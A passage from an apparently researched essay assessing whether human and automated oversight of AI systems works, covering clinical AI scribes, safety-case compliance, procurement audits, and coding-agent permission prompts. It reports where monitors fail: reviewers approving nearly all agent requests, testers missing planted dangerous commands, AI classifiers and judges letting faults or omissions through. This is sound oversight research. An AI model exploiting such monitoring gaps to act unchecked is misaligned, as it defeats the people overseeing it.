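A more specific warning seems to help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a randomised trial in which 72 doctors with AI training were given six cases and optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice again contained serious planted errors in three cases. One group saw only the advice. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and a numerical rating and coloured traffic light for each case. The rating and light were based on the average of ratings from three language models from different families.

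The doctors with these warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so it can't show whether the benchmark figure contributed anything. The traffic light also gave doctors a second opinion on the case in front of them, not just a reminder to be careful. It would help less with errors that all three models tended to miss, and a green light beside a wrong answer might make a doctor less careful than no light.

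The clinical director of the scribe company Heidi called for training as a safeguard. Every doctor in both of these trials had received training in AI, yet faulty advice still lowered scores in the first trial, so training isn't sufficient. The trials can't show whether training helps, because neither included untrained doctors, who might have done even worse.

Explanations don't always help reviewers catch errors either. *AI Consilium* (2026), which reviews earlier research, describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations didn't remove the effect. In another study, explanations made doctors more likely to agree with a diagnosis even though the explanations contained errors.

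A forced check makes the reviewer do something specific before continuing. Chanda and colleagues used a kind of forced check by requiring doctors to judge the cited sources before giving a final answer. The doctors still abandoned 15 of 23 correct answers when a source seemed to support the AI's mistake. No group could skip this step, so the experiment can't rule out that the check prevented other errors.

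A similar problem could affect the family practice's screen, where doctors confirm each drug name against the transcript. If the speech recogniser misheard the drug, the transcript and the draft will both contain the wrong name, so the doctor will see no mismatch. Playing a few seconds of audio would be a better check, because the recording doesn't depend on the recogniser.

Human review can remove many errors under the right conditions. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in clinical documentation, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. However, speech recognition often produces words that make no sense, whereas a generative scribe tends to turn them into plausible sentences. The paper also mentions simulations in which clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft, so a practice that allows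 one minute shouldn't expect the same results.

Even successful review doesn't guarantee that a person and an AI system will do better together than either would alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, the combination did worse than the better of the two. Results were worse for making decisions than for creating content. The experiments date from before mid-2023 and mostly concern other tasks, so they provide little evidence of how often doctors correct an AI scribe's draft.

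### From a missed error to harm

Almost none of this evidence shows what happened to patients when errors remained, and neither the Davis study nor the study by Fox and colleagues followed patients. At Davis, doctors rated severity by estimating what might happen if an error remained. Fox and colleagues likewise graded errors by their likely clinical importance.

In their letter *AI Scribe Safety*, Sorin and Klang (2026) argue that researchers should follow errors after the doctor signs the note, to establish whether anyone corrected them and whether they affected care. If a scribe leaves out a patient's breathlessness, the next clinician may not know that anyone discussed it. A wrong dose may be copied into the next medication list, a referral letter or another AI system's summary. They present no new data, but they explain why h is so hard to estimate, since the harm may occur months later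 in another clinic, where nobody connects it to the scribe.

Many missed errors probably do no harm, because a pharmacist queries the prescription or the patient knows what the doctor said. Those later checks don't make the doctor's review effective. If a hospital counts only injuries, it may credit its doctors with catching errors that other people caught or that happened to do no harm.

### How far this supports each view

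Supporters of well-designed oversight can cite the trial of warnings, in which changing what doctors saw improved their scores. The speech recognition results also suggest that people can remove most errors from a draft. But no study described here measured what share of a generative scribe's errors doctors catch before signing in an ordinary clinic, so the supporters' central claim about scribes is still a prediction.

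The Joint Research Centre's interviews lend some support to holding organisations responsible, because professionals deferred to their employers' interests and asked for guidance that only employers could give. The variation in editing at Davis may also be relevant. If some of it reflects differences in how carefully doctors review notes, the clinic is the party that can set a common standard and give doctors the time to meet it.

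The most useful result for structured assurance arguments is that the same notes had a failure rate of 28% or 97%, depending on the instructions. The claim that "95% of notes are accurate" means little in an assurance case unless the case specifies who judged the notes and by what standard. The case also needs separate catch rates for wrong drugs and omissions, because evidence that reviewers catch one doesn't show that they catch the other.

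Sceptics are right that health services rely on human review without having measured its effect. The experiments also show that trained professionals can follow bad advice, even after a warning. However, the evidence on scribes doesn't show that people can't catch the errors. When doctors in Chanda's study started with the right answer, they resisted the AI's wrong one about two thirds of the time, on questions that were probably harder than checking a drug name.

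### A trial with planted errors

Fox and colleagues propose giving their collection of flawed notes to clinicians and measuring which errors they catch when reading at a realistic speed. This would be relatively cheap and safe, but the clinicians would not have taken part in the consultations, so they could not check the notes against memory as doctors normally do. A trial that planted known errors in drafts during ordinary clinics would be more informative.

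The trial could randomly assign doctors to the usual screen and schedule, or to a screen with the relevant audio beside each drug and an extra minute for review. The planted errors should come from real fault reports and include omissions, wrong drugs and invented findings. As in the family practice's tests, the software would remove any planted errors the doctor missed. Researchers would count the errors each group caught, the correct statements it wrongly changed and the time it spent on review.

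Such a trial would not need to be very large. If every result were independent, it would need about 93 planted errors in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between catch rates of 50% and 70%. But each doctor's results would be correlated, because a careful doctor would catch more errors of every kind. With ten errors per doctor and a modest correlation of 0.1, the number rises by a factor of 1.9 to about 177, or 18 doctors in each group. If a doctor writes 20 notes a day and one in 50 contains a planted error, each doctor would finish in about five weeks. Measuring omissions and wrong drugs separately would take more doctors or more time.

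Doctors would have to know that the trial was taking place, and this could make them more vigilant than usual, so a low catch rate would be more convincing than a high one. Planting errors rarely and over a long period would reduce the extra vigilance but not remove it.

Because the software removes the planted errors, the trial couldn't measure harm. To measure it, researchers could compare a sample of signed notes with recordings, find the scribe's own uncaught errors, and trace them through later prescriptions and referrals. They would also need a comparison group of doctors who wrote their notes without a scribe.

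Supporters and sceptics could commit to their predictions before the trial began. Supporters would have to accept that a better screen and extra time weren't enough if doctors given both caught only half of the serious errors. If doctors with the usual screen caught 90% of them, including most omissions, sceptics would have to accept that ordinary review of scribes' notes works much better than they expected.

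## Whether assurance requirements are carried out and find faults

A doctor's check is only one of the safeguards around an AI scribe. The vendor and the hospital are also supposed to assess its risks before anyone uses it with patients. These assessments help only if organisations do them, they find real faults, and somebody acts on those faults. Evidence about whether organisations do the assessments is fairly good, at least in England, but there is much less evidence about whether the assessments make systems safer.

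### Missing safety cases in England

Digital tools in English health care legally need two safety cases, one from the manufacturer and one from the organisation using the tool, but no central body checks that either exists. For *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards*, Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues (2025) sent freedom of information requests to 239 NHS organisations to find out how many of these safety cases existed. By June 2025, 204 had replied, and 178 of those said how many tools they used, for a total of 14,747 deployments. A product used by ten hospitals counts as ten deployments, because each hospital needs its own safety case for it.

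Many organisations couldn't say which of their tools had safety cases. Of the 8,536 deployments with complete answers, 5,982 (about 70%) had no documented assurance. The widely quoted figure of more than 10,000 unassured tools assumes the same share for deployments without complete answers. Of the 9,292 deployments for which organisations could say whether both safety cases existed, 17.3% had both, but in the median organisation the share was 25.6%.

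The two percentages differ because the median counts each organisation once, while the pooled figure counts each deployment once. Suppose two small organisations have 10 tools each and fully assure five of them, while a large hospital trust has 200 tools and fully assures 20. The median organisation has fully assured 50% of its tools, but only 30 of the 220 tools, or 14%, are fully assured. In England too, organisations with many tools tended to have assured a smaller share of them.

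About 78% of deployments lacked the organisation's own safety case. For an AI scribe, this document should record whether the hospital's doctors have time to review the drafts.

The answers were self-reported, and organisations disagreed about what to count. One trust reported 3 tools and another reported 1,115. One respondent counted only its "five core EPR systems" (electronic patient records). If narrow counts like this left out tools without safety cases, actual compliance is even lower than reported. Compliance could instead be higher if some safety cases exist that nobody could find. Oskrochi sells clinical safety services, as the paper discloses, and could gain from stricter enforcement.

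Full compliance is possible, though. Thirteen organisations, including a trust with 50 tools, said that every tool they used had both safety cases.

Oskrochi and colleagues did not read the safety cases, so the 17.3% includes good and bad ones. They know of some that were barely altered templates, and others that an organisation had copied from elsewhere or failed to update after the system changed.

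A missing safety case also doesn't show that a tool has harmed anyone. The survey covered digital health tools of many kinds, including some clerical software, and collected no data on incidents. A council of Clinical Safety Officers has argued that the risk is probably lower for systems that have run for years without trouble. Oskrochi and colleagues respond with examples of faults that stayed hidden. In one, a coding error in a version of QRISK2, a calculator that estimates patients' risk of heart disease and stroke, went undiscovered or uncorrected from 2009 to 2016 and affected at least 260,000 people. This is a good reason not to treat a lack of reported problems as evidence of safety, but it doesn't show that a safety case would have caught the error.

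### One officer for about eighty tools

*Unfit for the future?*, an August 2026 follow-up by the same research team, looked at how much time Clinical Safety Officers have. According to BMJ Group, which publishes the journal, 163 organisations gave figures. NHS trusts had the equivalent of 1.3 full-time officers on average, and the boards that plan local health services had 0.4.

The average trust in the original survey had 107 tools, or about 82 for each full-time officer. At around 220 working days a year, an officer would have less than three days a year for each tool, including its risk assessment, updates and any incident reports. This is a rough estimate, because the two averages come from slightly different groups of organisations. The real figure is probably lower, because officers typically did the work alongside another job, and in 11 organisations the role belonged to a senior leader,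 such as the chief nurse, who had little time for it. A scribe whose vendor changed the model every month would need far more than three days a year.

The researchers identified four causes of low compliance:

- Organisations understood the standards poorly.
- Their governance was immature, and some had no central register of their tools.
- Their assurance processes didn't work well.
- They treated the safety officer's job as an extra duty for someone who already had another role.

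These causes reinforce one another. One trust said it didn't ask for the manufacturer's safety case when buying software, because suppliers "should provide this by default". An officer with one day a week for safety work is unlikely to notice that the document never arrived, especially if nobody keeps a list of what the trust has bought. But the researchers took the causes from short written comments and couldn't ask follow-up questions, so they can't say how much each one matters.

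Grimes and Oskrochi (2025) write in *The NHS's digital blind spot* that a letter from NHS England about AI scribes revealed that many clinicians were unaware of their legal obligations when using digital tools.

Neither study covered family practices, which probably have less access to expert help than hospitals. The invented practice that plants errors in its drafts and rehearses switching off its scribe is therefore likely far from typical.

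A legal duty that nobody enforces has left most tools without documented assurance. This supports the case for holding organisations responsible and weakens the case for relying on written safety arguments without enforcement. Oskrochi and colleagues want external accountability and a central database of manufacturers' safety cases. The follow-up proposes that the Care Quality Commission, England's health care regulator, enforce the duty.

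### Hiring audits in New York

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor test the tools for race and sex bias every year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had student investigators check 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18, or about 5%, and notices from 13.

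This 5% is not comparable with England's 17%, because nobody knew how many of the 391 employers used a tool that the law covers. For the same reason, Wright and colleagues could not call the other employers non-compliant. Employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers their tool. It applies only if the tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement, so an employer can conclude that its tool merely informs a recruiter and needs no audit. In that case, having a person make the final decision removes the duty to audit the software.

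### What testing has found in pilots

Singapore's 2025 pilot paired 17 organisations that used generative AI applications with 16 specialist testing firms. AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* describes applications from banking, health care and other industries, 12 of which kept a human in the loop. One of them, at Changi General Hospital, summarised medical reports. A testing firm used past records to test it for factual errors and bad recommendations on monitoring individual patients, which is close to the testing a scribe needs.

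The participants found that standard benchmarks were little use for judging whether an application got the facts right in its own setting, and nobody had a suitable set of test data ready. Deciding what to test was also difficult. Testing only the final output could miss the cause of a fault, so the foundation recommends checking intermediate steps, such as the transcript a scribe works from. AI judges assessed outputs in 14 of the cases. Human reviewers did so in 13, often to check the AI judges' scores.

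But the pilot could not show how often testing finds the faults that matter. According to AI Verify Foundation, each organisation named the risks it cared about most, and the testers examined only some of these in the time available. An organisation that worried about offensive language might never learn that its application left out symptoms. The pilot was meant to record emerging practice and had no comparison group of untested applications, so it could not show whether testing reduced the harm caused by the 17 applications.

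Kim and colleagues ran a smaller trial of the Carnegie Mellon framework, which uses interviews and a maturity matrix. They applied it to a private company's tool for tagging business documents, interviewing four people, and to a public agency's system for allocating housing assistance, interviewing seven.

The interviews revealed serious problems. The company had started developing its tagging tool partly because managers wanted to show that they were doing something with AI, although there was little evidence that the tool was feasible. Its developers hadn't adequately consulted the employees who were meant to use it, and one designer described "building something that no one was asking for". At the housing agency, a staff member wanted to know how the system affected people but had no way to find out.

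By then the company had abandoned its tool, so the diagnosis came too late to help. Kim and colleagues argue that outsiders should be involved while an organisation is still deciding whether to build a system, when mistakes are easier to fix and the people who made the decisions haven't left. This seems sensible, although the buyer of a scribe usually arrives long after that stage.

The trial tested only half of the framework. Kim and colleagues did not collect the systems' data, performance results or documentation, so they relied on what people told them. They also used the first system to help design the maturity matrix, so that system is a weak test of whether the matrix works elsewhere. They did the assessments themselves, and a busy auditor who had only read the instructions might find less.

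Six experts in auditing and governance then saw a ten-minute presentation of the framework. They mostly considered the framework comprehensive and usable but disagreed about how easily assessors could make mistakes with it. One expert could not "fathom" any organisation they had worked with submitting to third-party assurance. The researchers recruited the experts from their own contacts and people those contacts recommended. PwC, an accountancy firm that sells assurance, sponsors the research centre that funded the work.

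Kim and colleagues call this evidence exploratory. In a proper test, they say, researchers would randomly assign organisations to use the framework or not, help them carry out its recommendations, and follow their systems over time. Few similar tools have come close to this standard. An earlier review they cite found about two thirds of tools for responsible AI came with no evidence that they were usable or effective.

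### Ontario found the faults and approved the scribes

Ontario's procurement test found errors in the notes of all 20 scribes that Supply Ontario went on to approve. The Auditor General of Ontario counts 12 that recorded the wrong drug and nine that added things nobody had mentioned, such as a referral for therapy or a blood test. Seventeen left out key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two tests, and six did so in both. The audit's chart of error types includes only those six, so omissions can look rarer than they were.

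The test conditions favored the vendors. Supply Ontario sent them the recordings, and they produced the notes on their own and returned them with a signed statement that nobody had edited them. A vendor could have run a recording several times and submitted the best note. The Auditor General recommended live demonstrations for this reason.

The scoring made these errors almost irrelevant. The following figures combine the audit's separate rows for security:

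| Criterion | Maximum points | Average for the 20 approved vendors |
|---|---|---|
| Presence in Ontario | 159 | 136 |
| Data privacy and legal controls | 120 | 83 |
| Security, including risk assessments and audit reports | 93 | 55 |
| Contract negotiation | 53 | 47 |
| Clinical format of the notes | 47 | 43 |
| Business matters, including price and training | 28 | 23 |
| Accuracy of the notes | 20 | 12 |
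| Controls against bias | 10 | 6 |
| Total | 530 | 405 |

Accuracy was worth 4% of the points, and a presence in Ontario was worth 30%. A vendor needed 371 points to be approved and could have earned 407 even with zeros for accuracy, security and bias.

Supply Ontario was also lenient about documents, allowing vendors to either submit evidence of their security or say when they could provide it. Eleven of the 20 approved vendors supplied no third-party security report or certificate, and five supplied no assessments of threats and privacy risks. All of them declared that they had the necessary documents. When a vendor submitted an independent report on its controls, the evaluators checked whether it had arrived on time and listed any exceptions, but not whether the controls covered the risks of AI.

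Supply Ontario accepted most of the audit's recommendations. It now requires annual security reports in all its scribe contracts, and it will set minimum scores in future AI procurements. It refused to give accuracy, security and bias more weight, saying its mandatory and technical criteria together already gave them enough.

The minimum scores are probably the more important change. Vendors needed 70% of the points to pass, so a zero on accuracy would be enough to disqualify a vendor only if accuracy were worth more than 30%. A minimum accuracy score would disqualify that vendor even if accuracy were still worth only 4%. However, Supply Ontario would apply the minimum only to future procurements, and it does not promise in any of its responses to retest the 20 scribes it has already approved.

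*AI Scribes Move Quickly Into Canadian Care Settings* (Glauser, 2026) reports that some doctors considered the audit unfair. Henry Li, an emergency doctor who helped develop a scribe, points out that the tests took place in 2024 and that models have improved since. Li and other doctors add that they are responsible for checking the notes anyway. One doctor described correcting a draft that said a patient didn't drink alcohol, when the patient had two drinks a week.

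The tests may be too old to show how well today's scribes perform, in which case they can't support the approvals either. The argument that doctors will correct the notes depends on how often they catch errors, which Ontario did not measure. Doctors also did not have to confirm that they had read a note before using it.

In Healthy Debate's *If AI scribes were the test run*, Danyaal Raza and Sheryl Spithoff, two family doctors who use scribes, argue that Supply Ontario's reliance on vendors' unverified statements matters more than the scribes' errors. Doctors had been told that approved scribes met provincial requirements. Raza and Spithoff want the agency to learn from this before it buys a much larger system, a shared medical record for primary care across the province.

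The audit cites England as an example of better practice because NHS England told hospitals to use only scribes that met its safety and device requirements. But England also required safety cases for its digital tools, and most of the tools turned out not to have them. Copying England's rules would help Ontario only if somebody checked that organisations followed them.

A fault can also go uncorrected even when the vendor itself reports it. The same audit describes a face recognition system that Ontario planned to use for confirming people's identity online. In 2022 the vendor reported that a test group of 214 people was "too small", but the ministry did not sufficiently address the problem.

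### An outside review of Anthropic's risk report

Outsiders can sometimes challenge a company's account in public. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, explains why the company considers the risks from its models acceptable. One section covers catastrophic risks from AI that automates AI research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, read a private version and other internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

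The disagreement was partly about how Anthropic had described its uncertainty. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic said in its public report that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". The private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR used one of Anthropic's indicators to calculate that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97.

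*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's later estimate as roughly a doubling, with a range from about 1.3 to 3. A difference of 0.03 means little when the uncertainty is this large. A reader of the public report alone would probably have concluded that the threshold was still some way off, although the private version showed that Anthropic itself wasn't sure.

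Readers still can't check most of METR's reasoning. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR writes that the company "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic explained that this information could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose that there were redactions, and list which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. This is much better than a report with undisclosed redactions, but the public has to trust METR's judgement about the redacted evidence.

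An earlier review had no redactions, but its reviewers had much less access. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part of the review but did neither, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. A lack of redactions is therefore weak evidence of openness if the reviewers saw little confidential material.

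Some evidence suggests that a company will revise its account in response to reviewers. METR produced an original and an updated review of Anthropic's February report, and it expected the public report to change as the updated review described. But this case shows only that capable outsiders with good access can improve what one developer says about its models. A small scribe vendor may have no comparable reviewers, and a better report doesn't necessarily lead to a safer product.

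### Comparing assured and unassured deployments

A simple comparison of incident rates between deployments with and without safety cases could easily give the wrong answer about whether assurance prevents harm. A hospital with an active safety officer will probably record more incidents because somebody is looking for them, so its assured tools could appear more dangerous. Assured tools may also be newer than unassured ones, or belong to hospitals that are more careful in general.

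England's backlog would allow a fairer comparison. The law requires safety cases for every tool, so researchers can't tell hospitals to leave some tools without them. But there are too few officers to deal with thousands of tools at once. If the health service paid for extra officers, it could start with the most dangerous tools and then take the rest in random order. For a year or so, researchers could compare the tools that had been through the process with those still waiting. Reviewers who didn't know which tools had safety cases would check a sample of patient records for incidents, so the result would not depend on how diligently each hospital reported them.

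Such a study would have to be large. If 2% of unassured tools are involved in a serious incident each year and a proper safety case halves this, researchers would need about 2,300 deployments in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The survey found 5,982 deployments with no documented assurance, so there are probably enough, but one hospital could not run the study alone. If each safety case took five days, those for the first group would take 11,500 working days, or a year's work for about 52 officers.

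The researchers should also record which faults the officers find, whether hospitals correct them, and how often patients are harmed. If the officers find few faults and incidents continue, the assessments are probably missing important faults. If they find many but hospitals leave them uncorrected, as in Ontario, better assessments would make little difference. If hospitals correct the faults but patients are harmed just as often, the safety cases focus on the wrong dangers.

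A cheaper experiment could test the assessors. Researchers could build an AI scribe with ten known faults, such as a tendency to drop mental health details or a model that changes without notice, and give it to several assessment firms with the same budget and access. Buyers would learn more from the share of faults each firm found than from its accreditation. The results would also show whether the firms agree. If one firm found eight faults and another found two, buyers would need to know which firm had signed a certificate.

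## Whether oversight holds at high speed and volume

England's safety officers fell behind because they had too many tools to assess. People who review individual outputs can fall behind much faster, because a generative system can double its output in a week while the number of reviewers stays the same.

### The arithmetic of review

The number of reviewers an organisation needs is

N × t ÷ m

where N is the number of outputs a day, t is the minutes each check takes, and m is the minutes a reviewer can spend on checking each day. Suppose a hospital group sends 1,800 AI-drafted letters a day, a proper check takes two minutes, and a reviewer can manage six hours of checking. The group needs ten reviewers. If output doubles, it has to find ten more or let the time for each letter fall to one minute.

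Halving review time to double output can more than double the number of missed errors. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) uses a formula from search theory in which the chance of finding an existing error within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time it takes to find one. If κ is two minutes and 5% of the hospital's letters contain a serious error, the ten reviewers catch 57 of 90 errors before the increase and miss 33. Afterwards they catch 71 of 180 and miss 109, more than three times as many. These figures are invented, and the formula assumes that reviewers search steadily, which tired people don't. Lijo tested parts of the model on an AI reviewer but has no new data on people.

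Agents add to the volume that people must oversee through their actions as well as the documents they produce. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes 10,000 actions by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, inside the company. Of these, 9,280 stayed within a sandbox, a restricted area where the agent can work without permission, and 720 needed approval. At 30 seconds each, those 720 requests would take a person six hours to review. OpenAI gave them to a second AI agent instead, which approved 713 and refused seven. Codex found a safer alternative in four of the seven cases, so only three reached a person. Those three would take a minute and a half to review at the same rate, but the time saved is justified only if the second agent was right about the 713 it approved.

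### A company that doubled its code changes

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a goal of using AI to double, within a year, the number of code changes each engineer merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, the average active developer was submitting 44 changes a month, up from 21 in early 2025.

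The number of changes more than tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer's load doubled. The median length of a change also rose from 35 lines to 61. *Polycentric Generative-Assurance Theory* (Safaei Pour, Abhari and Fathi) cites field research in which reviewers became less accurate as changes got larger.

The company kept up mainly by moving review from people to AI. The share of changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share of changes on which human reviewers left a written comment fell from 39% to 21%. The median reviewer still wrote about three reviews with comments a month but roughly doubled the number of approvals without comment. It looks as if reviewers could do only a fixed amount of careful review and handled nearly all the extra load by approving changes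 without comment.

Yet the share of changes that developers later reverted, or undid, fell slightly. He and colleagues interpret this as evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. It is good evidence, but reversions are an incomplete measure for several reasons.

The share of changes that developers revert can hide a growing number of faults. If they revert 20 of 1,000 changes one month and 40 of 2,000 the next, the share stays at 2% while customers encounter twice as many faults. At this company, reversions per developer did increase, though more slowly than changes. A reversion also requires somebody to notice the fault, trace it to a particular change and decide to undo that change. Developers often write a fix instead. Bug fixes per developer rose 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all changes, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the additional fixes were for old faults or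 new ones. Security holes and code that is hard to maintain may not cause a reversion for years, if ever. Similarly, a hospital that counted only the notes its doctors retracted would miss a wrong drug that nobody noticed.

The company was also an unusually favourable place to try this, with unlimited budgets for AI tools and many new projects. AI adoption had little measurable effect in its older code.

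### What people do when an agent asks permission

Coding agents provide the best data on how people respond to a stream of requests. Until August 2026, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asked by default before it ran a command or changed a file. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of these requests. Most of the commands were probably harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't show carelessness. But users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented for whole tasks. They may read plans more closely because one decision settles a lot, or they may have stronger opinions about plans than about commands.

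In an experiment, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study, which replaced the text of one request partway through each session with an obviously dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic check that uses an AI model to classify each action blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

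The automatic check let 116 dangerous commands through, and the testers stopped six of them, or 5%, a lower rate than on the full set. Adding a person behind the software would have raised the total caught from 937 to 943.

The testers had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment, and people may be more careful with their employer's database. The comparison also leaves out false alarms, so a check that refused every command would have scored 100%. Anthropic also has a financial interest in the result because it sells the product. It made the automatic check the default on most of its plans, but still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

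Users were often already letting agents act without careful review. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks switched off. At OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of users had pre-approved every command beginning with "python", which lets an agent do almost anything. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) concludes from earlier research on security warnings that a permission request doesn't ensure that the user understands it.

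Experienced users seem to approve fewer of an agent's actions individually but interrupt it more often. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users let Claude Code act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. The experienced users interrupted it in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and intervening, and argues that overseers don't need to approve every action but do need to be able to intervene when it matters.

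That is plausible, but an interruption isn't always oversight. About a third of the interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The data show that experienced users were paying some attention, but not what share of dangerous actions they would have stopped.

Most developers in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) found supervising agents demanding even when their overall workload fell. The study recommends that managers leave enough time for supervision. It also proposes, as a hypothesis for others to test, that the strain leads developers to approve code they don't fully understand.

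### Letting low-risk actions run

Graduated oversight lets low-risk actions run freely and holds high-risk ones for a person, so that human attention goes where a mistake would do the most damage. Existing products do this roughly. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), some ask the user about every action, some ask only before an agent leaves its sandbox, and some ask the user to approve a plan and then the finished result.

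*Governed AI-Assisted Engineering* (Kang, 2026) offers a more explicit version for banks and other regulated firms whose agents write code. A decision function sorts each task into one of three tiers. In Tier 1, a person approves the agent's approach before it writes anything and the result before deployment. In Tier 2, the agent writes and tests the code alone, and a person approves only the deployment. In Tier 3, nobody approves anything, but software monitors the result and alerts a person if something looks wrong.

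The function applies these rules in order and stops at the first that fits:

1. Code that affects a function for which regulators require human oversight, such as credit approval, goes to Tier 1.
2. Code that affects customers directly goes to Tier 2. So does code that affects them indirectly, if it involves personal data or the bank couldn't reverse its effects.
3. If confidence in the classification is below a set threshold, the task goes to Tier 1.
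4. Code that is one step away from a regulated function, in the map of which programs depend on which, goes to Tier 1. Code that is further away but still connected goes to Tier 2.
5. Everything else goes to Tier 3.

Suppose a bank asks an agent to add a date filter to its mobile app, one of Kang's examples. The filter doesn't affect credit approval, so the first rule doesn't apply. Customers will use it directly, so the second rule puts it in Tier 2, and a person has to approve it before release. Lowering the threshold for granting a loan would be Tier 1, and changing the bank's internal testing tools would be Tier 3.

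The order of the rules causes a problem, though. The bank might be unsure whether the date filter also affects how it approves transfers. Kang intends uncertainty to lead to more oversight, but the function stops at the second rule and never reaches the confidence test. An equally uncertain task that affected no customers would reach that test and go to Tier 1. Affecting customers would therefore reduce oversight, which contradicts Kang's claim that higher risk never does. There is also a gap for internal work, since code that permanently deletes old staff records could pass every rule and end up in Tier 3. The bank could repair the function by applying all the rules, taking the strictest result, and adding a rule for anything irreversible.

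Kang evaluated the framework by analysis, without data from real deployments. The central estimate is that a firm would keep about 91% of its agents' speed, assuming that 70% of tasks run at 98% of full speed, 20% at 85% and 10% at 55%. The estimate does not cover how many faults would get through.

The conditions for relaxing oversight also look too weak. A type of task can move down a tier after 20 clean deployments in a row, if reviewers have rejected fewer than 5% and the compliance staff agree. Twenty clean results rule out only failure rates above about 14%, at 95% confidence. By Lijo's rule, showing that an error rate is below q takes about 3/q clean audits, or 300 for a rate of 1 in 100. A low rejection rate is misleading if reviewers have stopped reading. Claude Code's users rejected 3% of requests, which would have met Kang's condition. Kang lists fatigue among the threats and suggests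 tracking how long reviews take, but planting faults to see whether reviewers catch them would be a better test.

Singapore's guidance on agents is less detailed and in some ways safer. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, an announcement by the digital ministry (MDDI), warns that agents can increase automation bias. IMDA, the government agency responsible for the framework, tells organisations to define checkpoints where a person must approve certain actions, such as those that are high-stakes or irreversible. The code that deletes staff records would stop at such a checkpoint. IMDA also wants organisations to regularly audit whether human oversight is still effective, which would expose a reviewer who approves everything.

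The guidance lets organisations decide what counts as high-stakes and how well overseers must perform in the audit. In October 2026, Singapore followed its earlier testing pilot with a starter kit for testing agents. Chee (2026) reports in *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety* that the kit covers the tools an agent used, the data it accessed and the decisions it made.

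### AI judges as a substitute for human review

When there are too many outputs for people to read, an AI judge can screen them and pass on any that look wrong. Before relying on the judge, someone has to calibrate it by testing it on some outputs with known faults and some without, counting the faults it flags and the false alarms it raises, and setting its threshold accordingly. People have to supply or check the right answers for this test, and the quality of their work limits how reliable the judge can be.

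*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, from the team that ran the census of scribes' notes, did this for AI scribes using 500 pairs of notes. One note in each pair was sound and the other had a single fault, either a missing fact or something added or altered. The study compared eight judge designs by how often each gave the faulty note the lower score, which guessing would do half the time.

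The judges were right 79% to 94% of the time on added or altered facts, but 50% to 63% of the time on omissions. When given a single note without its paired version, as would happen in a clinic, none of the eight judges usefully separated notes with omissions from sound ones. Voting, different wording and software-optimised instructions did not solve the problem. The judge that the researchers' own company, Composo, uses in production also did little better than chance on omissions.

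According to the researchers, a judge asked whether anything is missing has nothing specific to look for, because an omission leaves no text to examine. They therefore had the AI list the facts in the transcript and look for each one in the note. The better of two versions flagged 36.9% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the sound ones.

Doctors did about as well in the experiment with planted omissions, catching a quarter to a third of them. The figures are only roughly comparable, because the doctors were reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients rather than consultation notes. They caught factual errors at about the same low rate. People may therefore miss omissions no more often than other errors, at least when they weren't in the consultation, while the judges are weak at catching omissions in particular.

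Suppose 100 of 1,000 notes leave out something important. A judge with these rates would flag 37 of them, along with 56 sound notes. A doctor would have 93 notes to read instead of 1,000, but 63 notes with omissions would go into the record without anyone looking at them. A hospital could accept that if doctors' unaided review was catching even fewer omissions, but it shouldn't describe the unflagged notes as checked.

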